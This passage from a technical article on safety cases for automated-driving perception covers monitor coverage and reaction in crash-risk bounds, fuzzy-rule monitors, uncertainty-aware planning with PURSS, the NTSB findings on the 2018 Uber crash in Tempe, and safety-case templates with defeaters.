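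Salay and colleagues propose estimating the last factor by inserting misses at random into simulated drives and counting the crashes. If the simulation included the monitor's reaction, it would be a good test of r but a poor test of c, because deleting a box from the detector's output doesn't reproduce the scores or internal signals of a real miss.

The value of r also depends on the brakes. In the study's worst case, the vehicle is braking gently from 40 km/h when it loses track of the stopped car 19.65 metres ahead and speeds up again. After 0.48 seconds, its strongest braking of 2.86 m/s² can no longer prevent a crash. From the same point, a vehicle that can brake at 7 m/s² would have about 1.1 seconds, so the same alarm would lower the risk more.

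ISCaP keeps most of the safety case intact when developers retrain the detector, because only the measured error rates and the coverage of any monitor change.

### A monitor built from fuzzy rules

*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) fills in this template for a YOLOv5 camera detector, using 8,753 images from the BDD100K driving dataset. Its monitor applies fuzzy rules, whose conditions can be partly true, to the weather, road type, time of day and measures of image quality, and does not use the detector's scores. Training produced ten groups of similar conditions. The rules marked two as unreliable, and the researchers excluded both from the ODD. The typical case in one group is a dark city street in clear weather. In the other, it is an overcast city street in daytime, which a vehicle could hardly avoid.

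For the remaining eight groups, the study gives a misperception rate of 23%. It takes the rate of stopped cars from Salay and colleagues and assumes that every dangerous miss causes a crash:

0.23 × 0.0022 × 1 ≈ 5.1 × 10⁻⁴ per frame.

At ten frames per second, this allows about 18 crashes an hour. The bound is so high partly because it counts one missed frame as a crash, rather than requiring 14. The 23% probably also includes harmless misses, since dangerous ones occur in only about 0.5% of images in the study's test of monitors. Replacing 23% with 0.5% would still give a bound of 0.4 crashes an hour, far too high to support a safety claim.

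That test compared the fuzzy rules with other monitors trained on the same data and with one that raised alarms at random. The shares in the middle column are calculated from the study's figures for the hazards each monitor removed and those that remained.

| Monitor | Dangerous misses flagged | Images with a needless alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 40% | 43% |
| Naive Bayes | 38% | 39% |
| Decision tree | 23% | 40% |
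| Neural network | 85% | 77% |
| Fuzzy rules | 0% | 3% |

The neural network looks best only if its false alarms are ignored. The published rates imply only about 13 dangerous misses in the test, of which the network flagged 11. A monitor that raised alarms at random on 77% of images, about as often as the network did, would be expected to flag ten.

The fuzzy monitor flagged none, so c is 0 and the formula gives no reduction in risk. According to the study, little safety was left to gain once the unreliable conditions had been excluded. That could explain why all the gains were small, but not why this monitor flagged none while others flagged some. Its few false alarms make it convenient, but a developer could not claim on this evidence that it prevents crashes.

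### Acting safely under every reading

An alarm is useful only if the planner acts differently in response. Otherwise, as Molloy and McDermid explain, the planner has to treat the perceived world as true, because it has nothing else to check it against. *PURSS* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2020) develops the approach in Czarnecki's slides, in which the planner may choose only actions that are safe in every credible state of the world.

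PURSS extends Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formal driving rules. One rule sets the minimum distance to the vehicle in front:

minimum distance = distance covered during the reaction time + own braking distance − front vehicle's braking distance.

RSS guarantees no collisions if everyone follows the rules, but it assumes perfect perception. PURSS replaces each perceived value with a range that should contain the true value with a chosen probability. It also replaces uncertain classes with broader ones, such as "lane obstruction" for something that may be a vehicle or a static object.

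Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues give the example of a vehicle in front whose speed is estimated at 30 m/s with a standard deviation of 1 m/s, so the 95% range is 28 to 32 m/s. If it can brake at 8 m/s², planning for 28 m/s adds about 7 metres to the minimum distance. Allowing only a one-in-a-billion chance of error would mean planning for about 24 m/s and adding 20 metres. They acknowledge that this caution may slow the following vehicle's progress, and they left the trade-off to future work.

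They also attach a condition to the uncertainty estimates, "as long as they are calibrated". Developers can test calibration at the 95% level, but at one in a billion they would need a good reason to trust the assumed shape of the distribution that far from its centre.

Missed objects are a more basic problem. If the detector misses a pedestrian completely, the road may be empty in every possible world the planner considers, and driving on would be safe in all of them. PURSS therefore assumes that, with the chosen probability, these worlds include the true one with all its relevant objects. The 10⁻⁹ requirement in Czarnecki's slides expresses this assumption for objects in the vehicle's lane.

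A free-space map could help by treating the lane as possibly obstructed until the sensors have confirmed that it is clear. As recently as 2026, *Learning to Navigate Under Imperfect Perception* (Bethell, Gerasimou and Calinescu) criticised existing approaches to safe navigation for assuming perfect hazard detection.

### The Uber collision in Tempe

Detecting the pedestrian isn't enough either. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. The vehicle was travelling at about 45 mph (72 km/h), and its sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash, and its report describes how the software classified her.

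| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between static and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the test vehicle's path |
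| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the test vehicle's path |

Each time the software changed its classification of her, it ignored her tracking history when predicting a new path, so it kept losing the evidence that she was moving across the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

The changing class was a strong sign of uncertainty, but the software was not designed to brake in response. The vehicle was roughly 48 metres from the point of impact when the class "bicycle" first appeared. It needed about 42 metres to stop within Uber's limits on how hard and how abruptly the software could brake. A rule to brake after several changes of class could therefore have prevented the collision, though Uber would also have had to find out how often the rule raised false alarms.

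The software detected an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, then suppressed braking for one second, during which the vehicle covered about 19 metres. Uber had introduced this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. The software also did not brake at full force when braking could only soften the impact. With 0.2 seconds left, it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator, who had been looking down for most of the last six seconds, began steering 0.02 seconds before the impact. An alert that late makes r practically zero.

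PURSS would not necessarily have solved this problem. Until 1.5 seconds before impact, the software predicted a harmless path under every class it considered, so a planner that allowed for all those classes at once could still have driven on. The possible worlds would also have needed to include a person who kept walking.

Volvo, which built the car, simulated how its standard emergency braking would have responded. Uber's system had switched this function off during automated driving. Assuming ideal sensors, it would have started braking 1.4 seconds before impact and avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement, because slowing the car gave her time to get clear. In the other three, the car would have hit her at less than 10 mph. Developers should therefore estimate r by simulating or staging whole encounters, since stopping distances alone can give too low an estimate.

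Uber later changed its software to keep the tracking history and to brake even when braking could only reduce the force of an impact. According to Fortune (2019), the company told investigators that the new version would have begun controlled braking more than four seconds before the original impact. That is encouraging for this one encounter, but Uber knew the details of the crash when it revised the software.

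### What developers have to show about the monitor

A monitor needs its own argument in the safety case. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021), from the British consultancy Adelard, provides a template for this argument. The template includes recovery actions and three guards, which cover the environment, the system's health and its behaviour. In an automated vehicle, these guards might check for fog, a dirty lens and an object whose class keeps changing.

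Developers have to justify the combination of guards as well as each guard, because guards that use the same camera, for example, may fail together. They also need evidence for the recovery action. For a stop in fog, that would include how often other drivers hit the stationary vehicle.

Salay and colleagues found no reasoning in these templates, among others, that connects crash rates with detector accuracy. ISCaP can supply that link.

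The templates' main strength is their use of defeaters, which are reasons why a claim may not hold. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the opposite of the claim, and an undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt it. Suppose a developer claims that an alarm prevents 90% of the collisions that missed pedestrians would otherwise cause. An assessor might raise these:

- In track tests, the vehicle avoided the dummy after only 17 of 20 timely alarms (rebutting).
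- The developers measured coverage before they raised the alarm threshold (undercutting).
- A later software update added a one-second filter (undercutting).

The developer can answer the second and third by repeating the tests on the current software. The first is harder, because if r really is 0.85, even a monitor that flags every error prevents only 85% of the collisions, and one with a coverage of 0.9 prevents 76.5%. The developer then has to improve the reaction or lower the claim.
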